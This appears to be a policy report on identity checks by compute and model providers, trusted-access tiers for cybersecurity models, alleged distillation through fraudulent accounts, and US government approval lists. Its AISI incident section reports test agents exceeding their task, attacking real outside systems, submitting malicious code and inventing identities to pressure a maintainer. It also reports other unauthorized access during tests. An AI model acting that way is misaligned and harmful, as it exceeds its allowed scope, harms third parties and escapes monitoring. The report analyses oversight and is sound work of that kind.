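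Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that firms were less likely to comply when the customer offered to pay a premium. Mentioning international law had no significant effect. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to comply. Some of the drop in compliance may be due to the drop in replies, if firms that never replied counted as not complying. Even so, a system that is supposed to examine risky customers more closely should have increased compliance.

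In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) studied 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that those in OECD countries, most of which are rich, complied less often than those in tax havens. A compute provider that relaxed its checks for customers registered in respectable countries could therefore be relaxing them in the wrong places. It also can't refuse every shell company, because many have lawful uses, as Zimmerman points out in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

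Stricter rules may not lead to stricter checks. Findley, Gullo and colleagues examined this in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022) by repeating the experiment and combining the results with data on how countries' rules on financial secrecy and customer checks had changed between 1990 and 2015. A regulator could test compute providers in the same way, by sending them invented customers, some with suspicious owners, and counting how many got through. This would be much better evidence than a provider's description of its own procedures.

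Penalties seem to improve compliance more than reminders do. Egan and Heim write that American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, though customers also became more evasive. The number of reports doesn't measure how many criminals were caught.

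Compute providers have an advantage over firms that sell shell companies because there are fewer of them for a dishonest customer to try, and such a customer needs only one careless seller. Suppose each seller has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. A customer who tries 20 sellers has an 88 percent chance of finding one that accepts, but if only five companies can supply enough chips, the chance falls to 41 percent. A large order for chips also usually involves weeks of negotiation over millions of dollars, which gives the seller more opportunity to ask questions. But the large sum also gives the seller more reason to accept the answers, as the premium did in the experiment.

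### Privacy, cost and displacement

Egan and Heim argue that a provider can apply a threshold using its own records of the number and type of chips a customer uses, how they are connected and how long they run. These records may also indicate whether the customer is training a model. The provider therefore doesn't need to look at customers' data, which companies that train or run AI models on rented machines may worry about. Some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see what a customer is doing.

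This reply works well for identity checks. But it also means that the provider can't tell whether a person approves an agent's actions, so an authority would have to ask the deployer or send an auditor to find out. The checks would also still require owners to hand over personal details that someone could steal, such as home addresses and identity numbers.

Providers might also need to compare customer lists, because a company could split a large order among several of them. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. Egan and Heim suggest asking the competition authorities for guidance, and using a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

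Cost is a more serious objection to financial-crime rules than it would have been to Egan and Heim's scheme for compute. They cited an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on complying with those rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They argued that their scheme would be far cheaper because only a handful of customers could afford to train a model like GPT-4, at an estimated $50 million, and the providers were mostly very large companies.

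The threshold in the November 2026 rule can apply to much smaller contracts. At an illustrative $3 an hour per chip, 760 H100s cost about $1.6 million a month. Data centers have to investigate the ownership of customers at that level, and probably of some smaller customers that might grow. A large cloud company should still be able to manage this work, but a small one may find it easier to turn away any customer with complicated ownership, including those that would have behaved well.

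Displacement is the hardest of the three objections to answer. A customer that dislikes the checks could rent computing power in a less strict country or buy its own chips. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the United States could lose business this way if it acted alone, and proposed aligning the rules with allies. They similarly opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because it might push them toward Chinese chips, whereas a cloud provider can monitor how much a customer uses and cut it off later. They would have required a license only for large-scale service to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

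The November rule extends to far more companies, since any large customer with a parent company in a listed country can trigger it. It also covers American chips in data centers abroad, so a customer can no longer avoid the controls by moving from a cloud company in Virginia to one in Japan. The rule can do little about customers that switch to Chinese-made chips, and BIS will need foreign data centers to report customers they would profit from keeping.

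A deployer of agents may not need to move. If the new firm ran a downloaded open-weight model on 50 rented H100s, it would use less than 7 percent of the November threshold. The rule would not require a license for that service, even if the firm's parent were in a listed country, and the compute provider would not have to ask who was overseeing the agent.

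## Identity checks by AI model providers

Most businesses that use AI agents send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API) instead of renting chips. The company running the model, called the model provider, bills them for the text it processes. The provider is often the model's developer, though cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to other developers' models. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can learn far more about the hospital group and the new firm than a compute provider could.

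### What a provider can see

| Information | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who signed up and who pays | Whether the account holder is acting for someone else |
| Company documents | That the company exists and a named person may act for it | How well the company is run |
| Ownership records | Who controls the company | Owners who hide behind other companies |
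| Network address and billing country | Where the requests seem to come from | Where the user really is |
| Request logs | What the customer sent and how the model answered | What the customer did with the answer |
| Patterns of use | How much the customer uses the model, and when | Why its use changed |

None of this directly shows whether anyone supervises an agent, but the logs may contain clues. When the agent in the running example decides to renew a prescription, the model sends an instruction to the deployer's software, which reports back when it has acted. If the software always confirms within a second that the pharmacy has the order, no clinician can have approved it first. A delay of several minutes doesn't prove that a clinician reviewed the order, because they may have clicked "approve" without reading it.

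### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

A business can start using a model after very light checks. OpenAI requires a phone number before a customer creates its first API key, the secret code that its software sends with each request, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*

OpenAI may ask an organization for more information before giving it access to certain models or features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks. For business verification, OpenAI may ask for the organization's legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and intended use of its products. It may compare these with government records and screen the organization for risk. For identity verification, a person shows a government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. An organization that fails verification keeps its existing access.

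Anthropic has introduced identity and business verification "for a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows a photo ID. A contractor, Persona, stores the ID and a selfie, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as during an appeal.

Anthropic doesn't serve some countries, including China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms from those countries, wherever they operate. Anthropic can start enforcing that rule with a company's name, address and registration number, but it would often need other records to find the owners.

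Google's published information is clearest about logs. *Beyond Training*, which sorts 20 ways of governing AI models in use and draws on company documents from May 2026, reports that Google's cloud service always records administrative changes to an account. Customers have to switch on a separate record of who accessed their data.

*Beyond Training* distinguishes an authenticated account from a full know-your-customer (KYC) check. An authenticated account lets the provider know which customer sent a request and trace it later. A full check, like the one Egan and Heim proposed for compute providers, would also look into the customer's owners and purpose. OpenAI's business verification falls between the two, but many customers never have to complete it.

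One reason for the lighter approach is that fully investigating a customer that spends $50 a month could easily cost more than the customer pays. Training large models involves a few big customers on long contracts, whereas API customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

### How long the logs last

A provider can investigate past requests only while it still has them. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google normally keeps logs for 90 days, but the period is 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, for work that could be either beneficial or dangerous.

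These periods may be long enough to catch a customer who is misusing a model now, but they are short for investigating accidents. If a pharmacist discovered that the agent had been renewing a drug the patient should have stopped taking 45 days earlier, OpenAI would normally have deleted its record of the first mistake. Investigators would then depend on the deployer's own logs. An authority that gives an organization more freedom should therefore require it to keep those logs for much longer.

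OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its monitoring logs or choose "zero data retention". A hospital has good reason to ask for this, since its requests contain patients' medical details. This is awkward for a scheme based on trust, because the provider may know less about a careful hospital than about a startup that accepted the default settings.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic argues that providers need both retained data and information about a user's institution to judge sensitive biology requests. Its staff searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways such researchers avoided its controls.

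One compromise would be to waive retention only for customers who keep complete logs themselves and let an auditor examine them. This would protect patients' privacy better, but the customer could edit its logs before the auditor arrived. The provider could make that harder by keeping a count of requests and a digital fingerprint of each one, but not the text.

### Resellers and cloud platforms

The provider's customer is often not the organization using the agent. If the new firm bought its agent from a health software company, the model provider would probably have checked only the software company. If the hospital group used Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon would identify the group through its account system, and Anthropic might know much less about the group.

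Unauthorized resellers are a more serious problem. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An identity check on the account holder would have revealed little about those customers.

Intermediaries could do the checks themselves, as banks do when they handle payments for customers of other banks. The model provider would have to verify that they did, and a reseller paid by volume has a reason to be lenient. An authority that wants to loosen an agent's autonomy limit should identify the deployer directly rather than rely on some company in the chain having passed a check.

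### The person or agent using the account

A provider may correctly verify an organization's identity and still not know who is sending requests from its account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI API keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. If the key's rightful owner had passed every identity check, the owner's record would have made the criminals look more trustworthy than they were.

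A similar problem arises without theft when agents share a key. Suppose the hospital group has permission to let its appointments agent act alone, but its billing agent must wait for approval. If both use the same key, the provider can't easily apply different limits to them. The group could give each agent its own key, with access only to the tools it needs, and cancel one key without stopping the other agent.

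In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments create a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. A pharmacy that received a prescription renewal could then, in principle, find out which agent sent it and which organization was responsible. Registration would make it easier to hold the right organization accountable, but it would not by itself show that the agent was safe or that anyone was monitoring it.

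### The distillation allegations

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and not illegal, but that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. A competitor that wants to do so anyway has a strong reason to hide its identity, so alleged cases of secret distillation are a hard test of account checks.

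In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Four months later it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added together.

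On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies made broader accusations in a joint advisory on distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), naming those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the six had gained unauthorized access to American models through direct accounts, cloud providers and resellers since at least late 2024, and that teams of developers had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies believed that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

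None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Two days after the advisory, Stan (2026) wrote in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the companies were not known to have publicly rebutted the specific claims. China's foreign ministry did reply, crediting the country's progress to self-reliance, and its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

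The companies' silence does not prove the accusations, and the public evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its figures depend on its own judgment of which accounts belong to them. Some of the advisory's details are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that people can use without an account.

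The evidence that distillation took place is better. AsiaOne reports that in an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models. That doesn't establish that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

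If Anthropic's account is roughly right, light checks did little to stop a determined customer. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign allegedly involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which would be normal for a business running an agent. The scale becomes obvious only when someone links the accounts. Anthropic also reports that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Losing an account is a weak penalty for a customer who can easily get another, but a hospital can't easily replace its name and license.

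The allegations are weaker evidence against strict checks, because Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the fraudulent accounts had passed document verification. Singh reported in April 2025 that an ID could verify a new OpenAI organization every 90 days. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organization, so 3,500 verified accounts would require 3,500 people willing to show their IDs, or many convincing forgeries. But the rule helps only where OpenAI requires verification.

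Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offered to the general public. This fits the idea that stricter vetting works, although Anthropic could have missed some attempts.

The three agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use and share information with cloud companies and resellers, which would help with the linking problem. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could be dangerous if the suspicion were wrong. Suppose a provider has 1 million business accounts, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 honest ones. If the hospital group were one of the honest customers flagged, its agent might start making more mistakes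 without anyone there knowing why. For a customer whose agent handles prescriptions, the provider should ask for documents or openly suspend the account before it considers degrading the answers.

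## Access tiers run by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic let some customers use their models with fewer restrictions. They developed these access tiers mainly for cybersecurity, where honest and dishonest customers often make identical requests. The hospital group's security staff might ask a model to find weaknesses in the patient portal so they can fix them, while a criminal might ask the same thing in order to steal the records.

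*Asymmetry by Design* argues that refusing both would favor the criminal, because attackers can use open models slightly behind the frontier or steal better ones, while law-abiding defenders go without. It recommends "differential access", which means shaping who can use an AI system's hacking abilities to give defenders an advantage. A developer would assess what its model could do for each side, choose a goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software, and then pick defenders who could help achieve it. The developer could offer low-risk abilities to everyone, but it would vet and monitor customers who use riskier ones and limit the most dangerous to a few users.

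Under this approach, a defender's access depends on how securely it can use the AI and how much other people rely on the defender. A hospital may score high on importance and low on security. One proposal would have a trusted operator keep the model, run simulated attacks on other organizations and give them the findings. Another would authorize many independent researchers to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) while the developer manages and monitors their access.

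### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) calls it an "identity and trust-based framework" with an invitation-only program for teams that needed more permissive models. Individuals can verify their identity online, while companies apply through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

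In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to help analyze software without its source code.

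By May there were three levels of access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the model responded to the same kinds of request at each level. When asked to demonstrate a published flaw in some web software, the ordinary version refused or offered safer help, such as a tool for checking whether a system has the flaw. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote a program to try it on a live website. OpenAI did not intend this version to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, so the main benefit to users of passing the extra vetting was fewer refusals.

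Customers may have to give up some privacy to use the permissive models. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers with zero data retention, especially those using another company's platform, because it would know less about who was using the model and why. A hospital might have to choose between confidentiality and better security tools.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release, and offered it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, and participants received $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

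Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group had roughly 50 organizations and announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries. The new partners had to meet security requirements, but Anthropic chose them mainly for their importance. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A group of nine hospitals would probably be too small to qualify on that basis, however well it monitored its systems.

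A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing's partners Claude Mythos 5. Fable passes some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. An Anthropic executive told teiss that if a college student asked Fable to find flaws in a piece of software, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A customer's approval therefore changes only the safeguards around the model. The safeguards seem to make the model only slightly less useful to other customers. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent.

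Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can steer the model themselves. The company's Claude Security product runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. This arrangement resembles the trusted operator in *Asymmetry by Design*, and it may suit a hospital that needs its software repaired but has nobody who could safely run a hacking agent.

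### The Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, each of which includes Mythos. The main conditions, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Security controls the applicant must have | User limit |
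|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | 75 |
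| Specialized Access | Authorized simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. From December 15, 2026, customers with Defense Access must also use phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived keys.

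An organization that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must prove that it has a security program, such as with an independent audit report or evidence that for at least 12 months it has paid outsiders to report flaws. It must also show that the team is skilled, perhaps through professional certificates. A security firm can instead use one credential in its own name, such as public credit for finding a recent flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or sample of its work.

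The firm in the running example is only four months old, so it could not use this last route if it wanted to test other companies' security. It might still qualify if someone had credited it with finding one flaw. That credit would be good evidence of technical skill but weak evidence that the firm is honest or would supervise an agent carefully.

Some grounds for refusal have little to do with an applicant's conduct, and even a well-run company may be unable to change them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October, lists the legal environment where an organization operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

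Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation of its policies. In its developer console, an organization that exceeds its user limit automatically loses special access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra users. Anthropic can easily enforce this limit because it can count the users itself, but a rule that someone must read an agent's logs every day would be much harder to enforce.

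Glasswing's members move into the highest tier without new approval for current models. Many of them got into Glasswing because an attack on their software would be catastrophic. That is a good reason to help them find flaws quickly, but it does not show that they can control an agent with few safeguards.

### Separate programs for biology

Biology presents a similar problem, since research on a dangerous virus could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers but blocks requests associated with weapons. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as its intended use. This review assesses safety practices more directly than an identity check does, though biosafety controls mainly concern how people handle biological material, not how they supervise an AI agent.

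Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was open only by invitation in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but Anthropic reports that researchers can now apply. Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

If a researcher doesn't have approval, Fable 5.1 could pass a biology question to Opus 5, so two runs of the same study might use different models. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model answered and to repeat important analyses.

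### Identity, security and supervision

The cybersecurity programs assess identity and purpose in the most detail, then the security of the customer's accounts, which helps guard against stolen keys. But applicants attest to most of these controls themselves, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

Neither company's published conditions for these programs include much about supervising agents. Companies and government bodies that want Red Team Access for in-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test of it in advance. This would discourage staff from deliberately attacking someone else's network, but it would not stop an agent from accidentally entering one during an approved test. The hospital group and the new firm could both obtain Defense Access for their security work by verifying their identities, describing the work and securing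 their logins, even if nobody at the new firm watched the agent.

The tiers also affect which requests the models refuse much more than how autonomously they can act. OpenAI noted in February that models could work alone for hours or even days, yet neither company's tiers limit how long an agent may run or how many steps it may take without approval. Customers in any tier can leave an agent running unattended overnight or approve its every command.

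Fewer refusals can still make an unsupervised agent more dangerous. Suppose an agent testing the hospital group's network at 3 a.m. mistakes a supplier's server for one of the hospital's. The software that screens the agent's actions might ordinarily block an attack on that server. If the AI company has reduced its safeguards, the attack may proceed unless the hospital has limited the agent's network access or someone is watching. A company that removes an automatic check for a trusted customer should ask what will replace it.

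A few of Anthropic's rules require human review. In Claude Security, a person must approve each patch before anyone implements it. A security firm that uses Mythos to serve clients must have its staff review the finished work before clients receive it. These rules cover only the finished work, so an agent could still do damage while producing it.

### What the programs have achieved

Anthropic says Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. By July the total for flaws of all kinds had passed 100,000, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarizes a Reuters report. The figures suggest that Mythos is very useful to defenders, but they count flaws found, not flaws fixed or attacks prevented. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that some security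 experts argue many flaws found by AI are not new or are hard to exploit.

In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The partners could find flaws faster than people could verify and fix them, and a partner with records of thousands of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for thieves. Anthropic might do more good by favoring access for organizations that can fix software quickly over those that can only find more flaws.

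OpenAI reported in April that its Codex Security product had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The number of flaws fixed is a more useful measure, but Codex Security is separate from the access tiers, so this figure doesn't show whether vetting customers helped.

### Unauthorized access through a vendor

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release, despite Anthropic's access restrictions. Fortune (2026), citing that report, wrote that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

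Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence at the time that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond the vendor. Even so, vetting about 50 partners was not enough when someone at another company could provide a way in. A tier's security depends on everyone who can reach the model, including contractors who never applied to use it.

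The background checks and device controls in the October program reduce this risk among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's own vendors need similar controls, and customers can't easily tell whether those vendors have them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lost control of the same family of models. Developers trust AISI enough to let it switch off safeguards that stay on for most customers. It was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but some of them took action against real people and organizations on the internet instead.

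AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

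AISI gave several causes for the behavior. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. The behavior began on July 25, but AISI discovered it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

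Nobody doubted AISI's good intentions, and it had more relevant expertise than almost any company applying for an access tier. Its expertise helped once staff knew about the problem, but nobody knew for up to three days. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with accidents in companies' tests. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

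The model also mattered, since the same institute had far more trouble with Mythos 5 than with the other models in the same exercise. The comparison is rough because faulty instructions affected only some runs. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports further evidence from a simulated recreation of the test. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

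An organization with good logs can still miss such behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests with safeguards off. A partner's faulty setup had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed the fourth until it came across more transcripts in August.

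AISI has since tightened its network controls and monitoring. Anthropic's two higher tiers require controls on outbound network connections, which might have limited the damage in AISI's test, but they do not list live monitoring of agents as a requirement. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. A customer's approval should therefore lapse when a much more capable model arrives, until the customer shows that its controls still work. Glasswing's members are instead moved to newer models automatically.

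### Who gets the best tools

Security companies compete partly on how quickly they find flaws, so early access to a better model can be worth a lot of money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that the two developers now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. It reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The developers also profit from selling restricted access, which gives them a reason to favor large customers.

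An OpenAI researcher told Axios that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company wants to base access on objective criteria and automate more of the decisions. Anthropic says it began with a small group for safety and intends to extend access to many more. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

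Even so, most of the early participants were large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others were established technology or security companies. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits for defenders, and the first recipients included smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits. Anthropic has a $35 million credit fund for securing open-source software.

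A small firm that gets access late can lose much of the benefit. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, the first partners, who got access in April, had a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months. A firm that first got Mythos through the October program had only 2 to 8 months, and its larger rivals had already used the model for half a year.

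Security requirements also cost more per person at a small firm. Suppose the controls for Red Team Access cost $60,000 a year regardless of team size. A company with 75 users would pay $800 per user, while a firm with two testers would pay $30,000 for each. Lowering the requirements would make theft easier, so it would probably be better for developers to subsidize the controls or let small firms share a secure service.

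Anthropic's rules for selling services also limit competition. A security firm can apply to use Mythos on a client's behalf and deliver the finished work. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt Mythos themselves. Small firms that planned to sell products of this last kind have to wait, while an established company can earn money from its existing services.

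A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Anthropic will also judge the new application, though, and it may sell security products that compete with the applicant's. An independent appeal would give the firm a fairer hearing, and developers could offer one without relaxing their standards.

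## Government lists of trusted organizations

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to influence which organizations could use the strongest AI models. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had made that choice themselves. By August, roughly 100 organizations had access, but the government had not explained how it picked them.

### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21, with technology executives present, but canceled the signing because he disliked the text. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 without a ceremony.

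The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests.
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
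3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which get the model early.

Each step is voluntary for the developer. The order does not define a trusted partner or set any qualifications. Its stated purpose for early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Separately, it directs officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

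The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory license. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company left off the list could not use it to challenge the decision.

### Two restricted releases

About ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, probably because it could not easily tell which users were foreign, since a company's registration number does not show the nationality of its staff.

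Many cybersecurity experts thought the directive was a mistake. Alex Stamos of Stanford University had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

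On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not name them. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that, hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it return Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

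Officials approved these customers before the framework required by the order existed. In early July they were still talking with AI companies about who should have access to new models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 17, 2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) adds that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak program would now need government approval. One of CNBC's sources expected the White House to get this power through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for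 software flaws. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing such flaws, but gave it no role in choosing who could use a model.

### The unpublished framework

White House staff briefed selected companies on the finished framework on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Uninvited companies did not learn what the framework required, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

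According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, although two days later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering adding them. During the government's 30-day review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

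In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said that membership of the whitelist might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but that companies that wanted to join did not know how the program worked. The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

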